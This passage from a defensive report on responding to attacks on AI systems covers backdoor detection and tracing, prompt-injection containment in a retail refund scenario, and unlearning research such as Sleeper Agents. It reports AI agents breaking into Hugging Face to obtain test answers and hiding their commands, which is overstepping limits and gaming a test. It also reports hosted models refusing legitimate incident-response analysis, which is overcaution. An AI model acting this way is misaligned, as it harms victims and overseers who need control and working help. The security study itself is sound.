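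Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the company could plant a backdoor in any classifier that no efficient black-box test would find. For certain simple networks, they proved the same for white-box access, even if the bank also has the training data. The proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions. Anyone who could reliably find the backdoor could also solve mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no practical computer can solve.

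*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the white-box result to language models, but only if normal training ends by scrambling the model with a cryptographic technique. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) write in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that this technique is still far too inefficient for practical use.

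Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for one class of deep networks: even unlimited computing power would not help the bank. Suppose the network's first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*. Honest and dishonest training then produce models whose probability distributions differ by at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. When *m* is much smaller than *n*, no test can distinguish the two kinds of model much better than guessing. The backdoor lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same, and this advantage grows exponentially with *n*/*m*.

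The result requires a first layer of fixed random numbers, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and whole-number inputs within a limited range. Developers do not normally build language models this way, so the result does not show that real backdoors are undetectable. It does mean that no scanner can certify every possible model as clean.

Practical scanners look for traces left by known poisoning methods. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) identifies three. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable. A backdoored model tends to repeat fragments of the data that poisoned it. Partial or misspelt versions of a trigger often activate the backdoor too. Microsoft's scanner extracts text the model has memorised, picks out suspicious phrases and ranks them by these signs. It works even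 when the defender does not know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms. Microsoft says that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor and that it needs the model's files, so a company that rents a model through a programming interface cannot use it.

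*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader test on about 800 backdoored models. The defender has the weights and knows what behaviour to worry about, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. One method tried about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 setups, but the researchers had added it to the list. A defender could try every token that a model knows, but not every possible phrase.

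No method found every backdoor, and three more sophisticated search methods never found the trigger. They found general jailbreaks instead, so an investigator who discovers a phrase that switches off a model's refusals may have found an ordinary weakness rather than sabotage. Hughes and colleagues could often distinguish the two by measuring how strongly a phrase suppressed the link between the model's weights and its refusals. They also found that some backdoored models scored up to 10% differently from clean versions on a truthfulness test, although their average scores across four tests barely changed.

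A scan that does not recover a backdoor's exact trigger can still give investigators a lead. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), a search of a model whose trigger contained the word "deployment" produced related phrases such as "you are now deployed", though none of them set off the backdoor.

### Comparing an attack with known ones

Responders can learn more from an alarm if they can match it to attacks that others have seen. MITRE maintains a knowledge base of such attacks called ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). It follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computers. Both are organized into tactics (the attacker's goals, such as gaining access or stealing data) and techniques (the methods for achieving them). ATLAS numbers each technique and links techniques to documented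 cases.

Kiribuchi and colleagues matched their own list of attacks to these numbers. Prompt injection, for example, is AML.T0051, and poisoning training data is AML.T0020. Two companies that report AML.T0051 know they mean the same method, even if their security products name it differently. Analysts can also use the tactics to decide where to look next. If they find hidden instructions in an email, they can check whether the attacker used them to keep long-term access, gain wider permissions or steal data.

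Kiribuchi and colleagues listed several attacks that ATLAS lacked in 2025, including prompt theft, malicious fine-tuning, and Rowhammer, an attack on memory chips.

Companies combine such knowledge with reports of current attacks to produce threat intelligence, which helps them anticipate and recognise an attacker's methods. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) reviewed the sources available for AI and rated ATLAS and the AI Incident Database as the most mature. The database held 1,366 incidents by March 2026, but it covers harm from AI in general, and most of its entries leave out optional details such as the attacker's intent. A separate database, AVID, listed only 40 AI vulnerabilities and 10 reports.

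Threat intelligence often takes the form of indicators of compromise, which are pieces of evidence that a system or data set may be compromised. For AI, Krawczyk and colleagues include:

- hashes of model files that contain malicious code, with examples from the model-sharing site Hugging Face
- the repositories and network addresses connected with those files
- suspicious model weights
- unusual patterns in a data set
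- altered training scripts

Hashes and network addresses work for malicious model files much as they do for other malware. Weights are harder to identify by hash because any further training changes them, and therefore the file's hash. Krawczyk and colleagues suggest similarity hashing, which gives similar files similar fingerprints and could help a company find altered copies of a known poisoned model. But a poisoned model may also closely resemble the clean one it came from, so a match would need further investigation. Krawczyk and colleagues leave designing and testing AI-specific indicators to future work.

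The best indicator of an attack may be something outside the model, such as a bank account number. Attackers can easily reword a hidden instruction, but the attacker in the invoice case needed an account to receive the money, so other companies could search their payment records for its number. If investigators recover a backdoor's trigger, other users of the model can search their logs for it. Microsoft's findings suggest that they should also search for partial and misspelt versions.

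### Drift, defect or attack

Most signals show only that something has changed, so the team must then determine whether the cause is drift, a defect or an attack. Drift is a loss of accuracy caused by changes in the model's inputs or in the world they describe. A defect is a mistake by the people who build or run the system. Microsoft warns that innocent failures can produce behaviour that looks like a backdoor.

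Suppose the bank's loan model begins to approve people who do not repay. The team can ask the following questions.

| Question | Drift | Defect | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the errors begin? | Gradually, perhaps as the economy changed | With a new release or data update | Often with an unexplained change, or with no recorded change |
| Which applications go wrong? | Many, across a broad group | All those that pass through the faulty step, such as every income entered by month | A few that share an odd detail or benefit the same people |
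| How does the live system handle old test cases? | As it did before | Differently, if they pass through the faulty step | As before if none contains the trigger; perhaps differently if someone replaced the model |
| What do the data records show? | The usual sources, with new patterns | An approved change that contains a mistake | An unknown source, or a change by an account with no reason to make it |

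The team should save the evidence before attempting repairs. It can then run the same cases through the live system and an earlier saved copy. If only the live system fails, something has changed in the model or the software around it. If both fail in the same way, the cause may be new inputs or a problem, such as a backdoor, that was already there when the team saved the copy.

Next, the team can change one suspected cause at a time. Removing a false page from a chatbot's documents, for example, can show that the page caused a wrong answer, but not whether an attacker planted it or an employee added it by mistake.

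These categories can overlap. Slow poisoning can look like drift, and an attacker may exploit a defect that the team has already found and considers harmless. An early label should therefore include how confident the team is in it. Krawczyk and colleagues describe GMF, a scheme for classifying AI failures in which reviewers can record how sure they are of each cause and quote the supporting text. A response team could do the same and revise the label as evidence arrives.

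## Finding the cause and the attacker

Once a team has decided that it is facing an attack, it has to explain what happened. Security staff call this attribution, and use the word for three questions: which component failed, which input or data made it fail, and who was responsible. A company can be nearly certain which component failed and have no idea who was responsible. A team that confuses these questions may accuse an innocent person or repair a part that was working.

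### From the component to the culprit

In the invoice case, the manufacturer can find the failed component in its own systems. The bank paid the account it was told to pay, and the payment tool passed on the number the agent had taken from its memory. The team can correct the memory entry in a copy of the system and rerun the payment several times. If the money now goes to the right account every time, the false entry was the problem.

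The team then needs to know what put the entry there. If the company logged the source of every memory write, the team can trace the entry to the January email. The team can also test this by giving a copy of the agent the same emails with and without the suspicious one. The result will be less certain, because the model may behave differently from one run to the next and some of the original context may be missing.

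The sender of the email and the recipient of the payment are not necessarily the attacker, who may have stolen the email account and paid somebody else to receive the money. The team can rerun the agent without the email to test whether it caused the payment, but no experiment can identify the attacker. For that, the team has to rely on records held by email providers, banks and the police, some of which the attacker may have set up to mislead investigators.

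When a system uses agents, it can be hard to identify even which component caused an incident. Pustozerova and colleagues note that an incident may start with the person or agent that began the task, the data passed along with it, a malicious agent or tool later in the chain, a misunderstanding between agents, or a mistake in the system's setup. Sometimes no single component fails. One agent might accurately summarise a thief's email asking for money, and another might send the money because it was instructed to trust the first agent's summaries. Both agents worked as designed, so the team has to decide which part to change, which is a question of design as much as evidence.

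### Tracing an error to training data

A poisoned model is harder to investigate than a false memory entry, because every training example may have influenced every answer. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) developed what they believed was the first method for tracing a model's error back to the poisoned examples behind it. One of their test cases was a face recognition model that misidentified anyone wearing a particular pair of glasses. The investigator starts with the model, all its training data and one such mistake.

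1. **Measure influence.** For each training example, the software calculates how the model's final layer would have to change to forget that example. Poisoned examples tend to call for different changes from clean ones.
2. **Divide the data.** The software splits the examples into two groups according to these changes.
3. **Forget a group.** Retraining the model without one group would take too long. The software instead adjusts a copy of the model until it has no preference between labels for that group, while preserving what it learned from the rest.
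4. **Repeat the attack.** The copy receives the input that caused the original mistake. If it is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the attack did not need that group, and the software discards the group as innocent.
5. **Continue.** The software divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can discard no more. Whatever remains is the suspected poison.

Shan and colleagues measure confidence by the loss, ℓ, which falls as the model becomes surer of the attacker's chosen answer. A group counts as innocent if:

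ℓ(after forgetting the group) ≤ ℓ(before)

They tested the method on nine combinations of attack and data set, eight with images and one with malware, with 1,000 errors each. Between 98.4% and 99.8% of the examples it identified were poisoned (its precision), and it found between 96.8% and 99.9% of the poisoned examples (its recall). A trace took about two minutes for 762 photographs and three and a half hours for 2.6 million. An older technique, which estimates the influence of each example separately, scored below 69% on both measures for a small image model and had not finished after 15 days on a larger one.

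The poisoned examples that the method missed seem to have contributed little to the attack. In the test with glasses, removing them before training lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images lowered it by 1.02%. Attackers who tried to disrupt the trace reduced its precision and recall by less than 4%.

These results are impressive, but the conditions were favourable. The investigator needs the complete training set, the training software and the exact input that set off the error, so a company that rents its model cannot use the method. Shan and colleagues also excluded attackers who change the weights directly. Each trace finds only the attack behind one error, so a second backdoor in the same model would remain.

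Precision also depends on how much of the training data is poisoned. In one test, a tenth of 50,000 images carried a backdoor trigger. The published rates imply that the method found about 4,945 of the 5,000 poisoned images and wrongly flagged about 25 of the 45,000 clean ones, or 0.055%. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in a language model with only 250 poisoned documents, out of roughly 150 million if all were of similar length. At the same error rate, the method would wrongly flag more than 80,000 clean documents. The rate might not carry over to language models, but the example shows why 99% precision on image classifiers is little evidence of similar precision on language models.

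A list of poisoned examples does not identify who supplied them, so Shan and colleagues rely on records of where each example came from, which may point to an unreliable data vendor or a server that an intruder broke into. They particularly emphasize precision because a false match could lead to a false accusation.

In federated learning, several parties train one model together while keeping their own data, so a trace can lead directly to a participant. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts from an input the finished model got wrong and works back to the participants who poisoned the model. The researchers tested it on five data sets, including against attacks designed to evade it, and proved that it can separate malicious participants from honest ones under a formal definition of poisoning.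 The participant it identifies may still not be the attacker, because an intruder may have been controlling, for example, a participating hospital's computer.

### Tracing an answer to a retrieved document

Many applications answer questions using documents they fetch when a question is asked, so the poisoned text may be in those documents rather than in the training data. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a method for tracing attacks on these systems. It could help a company whose chatbot recommended a fraudulent website because someone had added false pages to the documents it uses.

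1. A customer reports the wrong answer, perhaps with a feedback button, and the report includes the question.
2. The application's own search tool fetches the passages that best match the question, say five of them.
3. A language model, which need not be the one behind the chatbot, reads each passage beside the question and the wrong answer. It judges whether the passage led to that answer.
4. The software removes the passages that the model blames and searches again.
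5. It stops when it has found five passages that the model considers harmless.

If the attacker planted eight false pages, the first search might return five of them, and the second might return the other three and two honest pages. A third search would return only honest pages. The method doesn't have to check the whole collection, which may hold millions of entries, because the chatbot will only fetch false pages that the attacker has made similar to the question they expect users to ask.

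The company needs access to its documents but not to the inner workings of the search tool or the language model, so the method is more practical than Shan and colleagues' for a business that rents both. Zhang and colleagues found it effective against three known attacks on three data sets, and robust against two more they designed to defeat it.

The method depends on somebody noticing a bad answer. It looks for the passages that caused the answer, whatever the writer's motive, so it might flag an out-of-date page that an employee wrote in good faith. Zhang and colleagues report that it can also recognise cases where the documents are fine and the language model learned something false in training.

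Safety training can make a language model refuse to discuss a harmful passage, even when the investigator only wants to know whether the passage caused the wrong answer, so Zhang and colleagues wrote detailed instructions to keep the model on its task.

### Tracing an agent's action

If the company kept a full trace of the agent's activity, investigators can work backwards from the harm. In the invoice case, they can search for the false account number and trace the payment back to the memory entry, and from there to the email. Because the agent's behaviour varies, the team should run it many times with the entry and many times without it. If the agent pays the attacker in 95 of 100 runs with the entry and in none without it, the entry almost certainly caused the payment. If it pays the attacker in 12 runs with the entry and 9 without it, the team should keep investigating.

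Investigators can easily search for a number because the agent copies it exactly, but an instruction to "treat urgent requests as already approved" might influence a dozen later decisions without any of those words appearing again. In that case, investigators have to guess which earlier passages mattered and test them one at a time. Two passages may also cause harm only if the agent reads both.

Delegation makes the investigation harder. If an agent used an employee's account instead of its own, the bank's records will show that the employee made the payment. When several agents run on different machines, their clocks may be out of sync, so an effect can seem to come before its cause. Pustozerova and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to trace a cause through a chain of delegated permissions without exposing confidential information.

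### Why the attacker is harder to find

Investigators usually trace an attack first to an account, which is weak evidence of identity because anyone can open a free one under a false name or use one whose password has leaked. Blocking the account may still be sensible, since a mistake is easy to reverse, but accusing its owner in public or in court requires much stronger evidence.

An attack may offer few clues about who carried it out. Malicious software often contains reused code or the address of a server the attacker controls, which analysts can compare with earlier cases, but a prompt injection may be two sentences of ordinary English. An attacker can copy those sentences from a published example or have a language model write new ones in any style, so their wording and spelling are weak evidence of who the attacker is.

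Attacks also transfer between models. In 2025, CERT/CC found that nearly identical jailbreaks worked on several rival companies' services. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's model, or on a downloaded one, and then use it against another company's. In that case, the victim's logs will contain the successful attempt but not the earlier failures, which might have revealed more.

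Hostile text often reaches an AI system through a third party that had no part in the attack. If an agent comparing hotel prices finds hidden instructions on a booking site, the attacker may have posted them in a guest review. The victim has to ask the site's owner for the record of who posted the review, and by then that record may no longer exist. The manufacturer can decide how long to keep its own logs, but not how long an email provider or a website keeps theirs. The delay can be much longer with training data, since a model may learn from a page that someone altered years earlier.

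### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a site where developers share AI models and data sets. In July 2026, a system of AI agents broke into part of its internal infrastructure, and the company had to investigate without knowing who or what was behind it.

Hugging Face detected the attack with AI. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), language models sort its security records to separate real warnings from everyday noise, and several warnings taken together revealed the intrusion. Co-founder Thomas Wolf later described the incident in the Financial Times. A Chinese summary of that article, *被OpenAI的AI攻破之后，Hugging Face创始人刊文* (鲍, 2026), dates the first alerts to Saturday, 11 July.

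The attacker's last recorded action was on 13 July, so the intrusion continued for about two days after the alerts began. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This change suggests that the software detected the attack before people acted on it.

The responders then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents built a timeline, listed the credentials that the intruder had touched, extracted indicators of compromise, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this work took hours, when it would usually take days.

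Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, on 27 July. Its summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), reports about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) says that most of the actions failed.

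Much of this detail came from the agent's logs in the code sandbox (an isolated space for running programs) it had been working from, which was on another company's platform. Hugging Face recovered some of these logs while stopping the attack, then matched them with its own records. The agent had split up and encrypted many of its commands, and the responders used a language model to decipher most of them. Without the sandbox logs, they would probably have known only what the commands did on Hugging Face's own machines.

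Suspicion can also easily fall on the wrong company. The sandbox belonged to a customer of the cloud provider Modal, and the customer had left it open to the internet. Forlini reports that Modal said the agent had accessed its systems, and that Hugging Face then revised its report to clarify that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure.

### Refusals during the investigation

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models that run on their providers' computers. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. According to Forlini, the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and they refused a large part of the work.

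A safeguard that judges only the text of a request has little evidence for telling a responder from an attacker, because a responder asking what a malicious command does may use almost the same words as an attacker asking how to use it. The detectors that Shire and Kim tested similarly mistakenly flagged harmless prompts about security.

The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own computers. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials, inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test in advance a capable model they can run themselves. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

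The advice is sound, though Hugging Face has an interest in it because its business centres on open models. It also has expertise and hardware that many victims lack. A hosted provider could instead check who is asking. OpenAI has a programme that gives approved security teams wider access to its models, and Hugging Face was admitted to it after the attack. A company that waits for an incident before applying may lose the most important hours of its response. Jake Moore of the security company ESET, quoted in ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* (2026), warned that if safeguards hinder incident response, more companies will move to models without them.

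Running the model in-house solves the problem of refusals, but the model is still exposed to hostile input. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that attackers can exploit weaknesses in agents that analyse incidents. An intruder who expects an AI to read the log could leave instructions in it, for example to treat certain commands as routine maintenance. The analysing agent should therefore not be able to change systems or send data out, and a person should check its main conclusions against the original log.

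### Identifying the model

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it said that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, apparently using a framework built for security research. It did not know which model the agents ran on, or whether the attacker had jailbroken a hosted model or downloaded an open one. A log of commands shows what an agent did, but several models could have written the same commands. The records needed to answer these questions were on the computers of whoever ran the model.

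Those computers belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing its models' hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and they connected it with Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) draws on a conference talk by OpenAI to explain how staff made the connection. During its investigation, OpenAI had found credentials for Hugging Face and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the intruder had used them.

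On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible, naming GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. It did not publish a more exact account until 26 August, when it reported that an internal research model had driven most of the attack, while agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had reproduced one exploit and copied some private data.

| Question | What Hugging Face reported on 16 July | What emerged later |
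|---|---|---|
| Which component failed? | The system that processes data sets | More technical detail, in its report of 27 July |
| Which input caused the failure? | A malicious data set | The sequence of commands that followed |
| What did the intruder reach? | Some internal data sets and several credentials, with checks on customer data still under way | Customer content in five data sets, apparently connected with security tests, and some records of searches |
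| Which model was it? | Unknown | Several OpenAI models, mainly an internal one |
| What was the aim? | Not stated | To find the answers to a test that OpenAI had set its models |

Hugging Face could answer the questions about its own systems within days, with some help from the sandbox logs, but it needed OpenAI to identify the model. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know about the attack until it read Hugging Face's disclosure. If so, Hugging Face was right to publish before it could name the attacker, because the disclosure reached the only company that could identify the model.

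OpenAI's claim that its own models were the source of the attack is believable partly because the admission was embarrassing. The company also had the security firm CrowdStrike check its understanding of events. Few victims can expect this much help. A criminal running an open-weight model on rented computers would not have contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials, and no model provider would have had logs to search.

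Identifying the models did not settle who was legally responsible. Schneier compares the case with the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped, and asks why the US has not charged OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. That law generally applies to people who intentionally access computers without permission, and OpenAI maintains that no human directed its agents' actions.

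## Containing the attack and restoring the system

Responders often have to stop an attack before they know who is behind it. Hugging Face, for example, ended the July 2026 intrusion about a week before OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Responders can contain an attack with only a rough idea of how it works, but they need a much more exact one to repair the system, because if they miss part of the cause, they may put the system back into service with that part still in place.

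Suppose an online retailer has an AI agent that handles 20,000 support tickets a day and can issue refunds. The agent looks up answers in an index of help pages, to which the retailer's software adds copies of posts from a public customer forum. An attacker posts an article about damaged parcels on the forum, with a hidden instruction to skip the request for photographs and refund anyone who mentions a certain courier code. Twelve days later, a clerk notices a run of refunds with no photographs attached.

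### Finding the affected conversations

The agent handled 240,000 tickets in those 12 days. According to the retailer's log, it retrieved the poisoned article in 0.3% of them, or 720 conversations. Reviewing these at five minutes each would take 60 hours. Without a log of which documents the agent used for each ticket, the team might have to check all 240,000, which would take 20,000 hours.

The team should start with the conversations that ended in a refund, because the payment company may still be able to reverse some of the refunds. It should read the other conversations too, since honest customers with damaged parcels may have received bad advice. It also needs to look for copies of the article and anything else the same forum account posted.

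More than 720 conversations may be affected if the agent writes notes for its own later use. One note might read "claims with this courier code need no photographs", which could cause an error in a later conversation that never retrieved the article. The team therefore lists the notes that the agent wrote during the 720 conversations, then the conversations that used those notes, then any notes written in those conversations, and so on until it finds no more.

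### Containment options and their costs

The retailer does not have to wait for the end of this review to act. Each of its options stops something different.

| Action | What it stops | Cost to the retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the agent off | All further harm through the agent | People must answer 20,000 tickets a day, which takes more than 330 staff at 60 tickets each |
| Remove the refund tool | False refunds | Customers with genuine claims wait for a person |
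| Freeze the index and the agent's memory | New poisoned entries | The agent misses new prices and policies, and the existing poison remains |
| Filter out the courier code | Attacks that use the known wording | The filter blocks some honest customers and misses other wordings |
| Limit queries or refunds per customer | Rapid, repeated attempts | Busy customers wait, while a patient attacker continues slowly |
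| Roll back the model | Harm from a recent change to the model | The agent loses later improvements, and the poisoned article still works |

Removing the refund tool is the best first step here. If 5% of tickets involve a refund, people have to handle 1,000 tickets a day instead of 20,000, and the agent can keep answering questions about delivery times. The team can then remove the article from the index.

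The right containment step depends on the attack. A company that suspects model extraction would limit queries first, and one that suspects a backdoor in a recent version would roll the model back to an earlier version. If the support agent were sending customers' addresses to strangers, the retailer should probably switch it off, because a disclosure can't be reversed the way a refund might be.

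The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), matches containment to the type of system. It recommends resetting memory in systems that have it, quarantining the data sources of systems that retrieve documents, and disabling an agent's tools. For a simple chatbot, it suggests, among other measures, lowering the temperature, which makes the output less random. This seems weak against prompt injection, because a model that usually follows a hidden instruction may then follow it more consistently.

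CoSAI also advises responders to copy the evidence, including the state of the index and the model's weights, before containing the attack. The retailer's agent retrieves the article about 60 times a day, so a 20-minute delay for copying would expose roughly one more customer. The team can prevent a false refund during that time by removing the refund tool first, which destroys no evidence. Responders would have much less time to copy evidence if an attacker were deleting files or copying a customer database.

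### Permissions and the network

Responders traditionally contain a compromised computer by disconnecting it from the network. This works less well for an agent, because its harmful actions usually go through connections it needs for its job. For example, a compromised support agent sends false refunds to the same payment service as genuine ones, so a firewall can't distinguish them.

Some of an attack's traffic may never cross the victim's network. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a weakness in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that came to light in 2025. Hidden instructions in an email could make the tool search a user's Gmail inbox for sensitive data and send it to an attacker's website. The request came from the servers that ran the tool, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software might have recorded nothing.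 Responders could have stopped the leak by withdrawing the tool's access to Gmail, but not by disconnecting the user's laptop.

The retailer should block the agent's refunds outside the model. The attacker's text may override a system prompt instruction that forbids refunds, but if the payment service rejects the agent's key, no wording can produce a refund. Removing the refund tool from the agent's list is weaker than revoking the key, because the agent may be able to run its own programs or pass the task to another agent that still has access.

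### Old snapshot or selective rebuild

Deleting the forum article leaves behind data that came from it. An index usually stores a document as short passages, each with an embedding, which is a list of numbers that the search tool uses to match passages by meaning. CoSAI advises teams to rebuild the embeddings after removing poisoned data. Saved answers, summaries and the agent's notes may also contain the attacker's instruction.

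The retailer could restore a snapshot of the index and memory from 13 days ago, the day before the article appeared. This is quick and removes copies the team has not found, but it also discards 12 days of legitimate work. If staff changed 400 help pages in that time, including one about a dangerous battery, the restored agent would give customers the old safety advice. The snapshot is also clean only if the attacker planted no earlier articles.

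A selective rebuild keeps the current data and deletes only what the team has traced to the article. This keeps the agent up to date but leaves behind any copy missing from the logs.

The retailer can combine the two by restoring the snapshot, then adding the 400 changed pages after someone has checked that each came from staff. At five minutes a page, checking takes about 33 hours, and the team can start with the battery page. The agent may have written tens of thousands of notes in 12 days, too many to check by hand, so the team restores only those that the log links to an approved source. Some customers will have to repeat their preferences, which is a minor inconvenience.

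This would not suit every case. The false memory in the invoice agent sat unused from January to September, so a clean snapshot would have been about eight months old. A selective rebuild makes more sense in that case.

### Retraining a poisoned model

The retailer never trained its model on the forum article, so the model's weights need no repair. If it had, the most reliable remedy would be to retrain the model from scratch without the poisoned data. This can be extremely expensive for a large model, and a company that rents its model has to ask the provider to do it.

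Retraining also depends on finding the poisoned data, because any poisoned examples the team misses can teach the new model the same trigger (Schoepf and Foster, 2024, *Potion*). The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested needed more than 100 poisoned documents, so removing 200 out of 250 might be enough. But if the attacker planted 5,000, removing 95% of them would still leave 250, enough for a working backdoor. Other backdoors may need fewer documents, so a team should not treat 100 as a safe number.

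Machine unlearning is meant to repair a model with less computing power than retraining. It adjusts the trained model to behave as if it had never learned from certain examples. Researchers developed much of it for privacy, to delete people's data on request. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) tested seven methods on poisoned models under generous conditions. Each method received every poisoned example and up to a tenth of the computing power used for the original training. The models were a small image classifier and a 355-million-parameter language model that classified film reviews.

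No method removed every kind of poisoning. In one test, the attacker altered 1,250 of 50,000 training images to lower the classifier's overall accuracy. These are the results after ten passes through the data.

| Treatment | Accuracy on test images |
|---|---|
| None | 69.6% |
| Further training on the clean data | 86.7% |
| SCRUB, which trains the model to keep its old answers on clean data and abandon them on poisoned data | 84.2% |
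| Further training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Retraining the last layers from scratch | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do badly on the poisoned data | 10.0% |
| Retraining the whole model from scratch | 89.2% |

Two unlearning methods left the model worse than the attack had, and gradient ascent reduced it to guessing among ten categories. Even the best method did worse than retraining from scratch for the same ten passes through the data. This comparison may underrate unlearning, because a small image classifier learns most of its task in ten passes, while a large language model might be far from finished after a tenth of its usual training.

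Attacks on particular images were harder to undo. Further training on clean data kept the classifier accurate but hardly weakened the attacks. Gradient ascent weakened them somewhat but lowered accuracy by well over ten percentage points.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they tested on simpler models. Poisoned examples move a model's parameters further than the same number of ordinary examples do, so undoing the change takes more training. They also move the parameters almost at right angles to the direction in which clean data moves them, so training on clean data does little to reverse the change. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", adds that poisoned examples are meant to have indirect effects, so a model might stop reproducing the examples and still behave as the attacker wanted.

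### How unlearning can move a backdoor

Gradient ascent has another weakness, which Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain with the mathematics of a text classifier. Suppose a trigger word makes a news classifier label any article "Sports". The classifier gives each category *k* a score *z*ₖ and converts the scores into probabilities *p*ₖ. Its loss on a poisoned example is −log *p*(Sports), and a small change in each score changes the loss at these rates:

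- for Sports: *p*(Sports) − 1
- for every other category: *p*ₖ

Gradient ascent raises the loss, so it lowers the score for Sports and raises the other scores in proportion to their current probabilities. If the classifier gives Sports 90%, Business 6%, World 3% and Science 1%, Business gains fastest, whatever the article is about. The trigger may then produce "Business" instead, and a team that tested only for "Sports" would wrongly conclude that the repair had worked.

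Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model on pairs of texts that differ only in the trigger, and penalise any difference between its two answers. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answers' probability distributions (the average information lost by using one in place of the other) is at most *ε*, the trigger can change the probability of any outcome by at most √(*ε*/2). They report that, on three data sets, this removed more of the trigger's influence than existing methods did. But the defender must know the trigger or have reconstructed it, and the limit covers only the triggers used in training.

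### Further training and replacement

Ordinary further training sometimes removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues gave a model with eight billion parameters a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests. After further training on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor almost never worked. Training aimed at the bad behaviour took far fewer examples. When the trigger made GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German, training on about 100 German questions with English answers reduced the attack's success rate to below 30%. However, the defender can choose such examples only if they know what the backdoor does.

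Other backdoors last longer. Hubinger and colleagues found in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that backdoors in Claude-family models survived standard safety training, especially in larger models. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo in which backdoors with short triggers nearly vanished after one round of renewed safety training. Those with extended triggers survived several rounds, so an attacker who knows this can choose an extended trigger to make a backdoor harder to remove.

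A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the unknown backdoor disappears as well. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, using tool-using agents built on a single eight-billion-parameter model. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In some of the other cases, the attacker's trigger survived but now set off the defender's backdoor. Once the model had been trained to ignore the known trigger, the original attack worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

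Backdoors were harder to remove when one model had several. When Huang and colleagues planted two to four together, the first step erased only about 36% of them, although the second step still dealt with 19 of 21. They still found traces of the original trigger inside one repaired agent that behaved normally. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, also found in three families of models that teaching a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others.

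These results make the indirect method worth trying when a company has no clean model to return to. The researchers could check whether it worked because they had planted the original backdoors themselves, but a company facing a real attack would not know whether its model was among the 35 successes or the five failures.

Replacing the model is safer when a trustworthy alternative exists, such as a version saved before the poisoning or a model from a different supplier. The replacement should not have been trained on the poisoned data or derived from the poisoned model. The company must also retest the rest of the system, since prompts and filters that worked with the old model may not work with the new one.

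Further training needs similar checks for side effects. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 unpoisoned examples, and its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 50%. Part of the drop came from the model explaining its answers instead of choosing a letter, but software that expected a letter would still have failed.

### Passwords, keys and stolen weights

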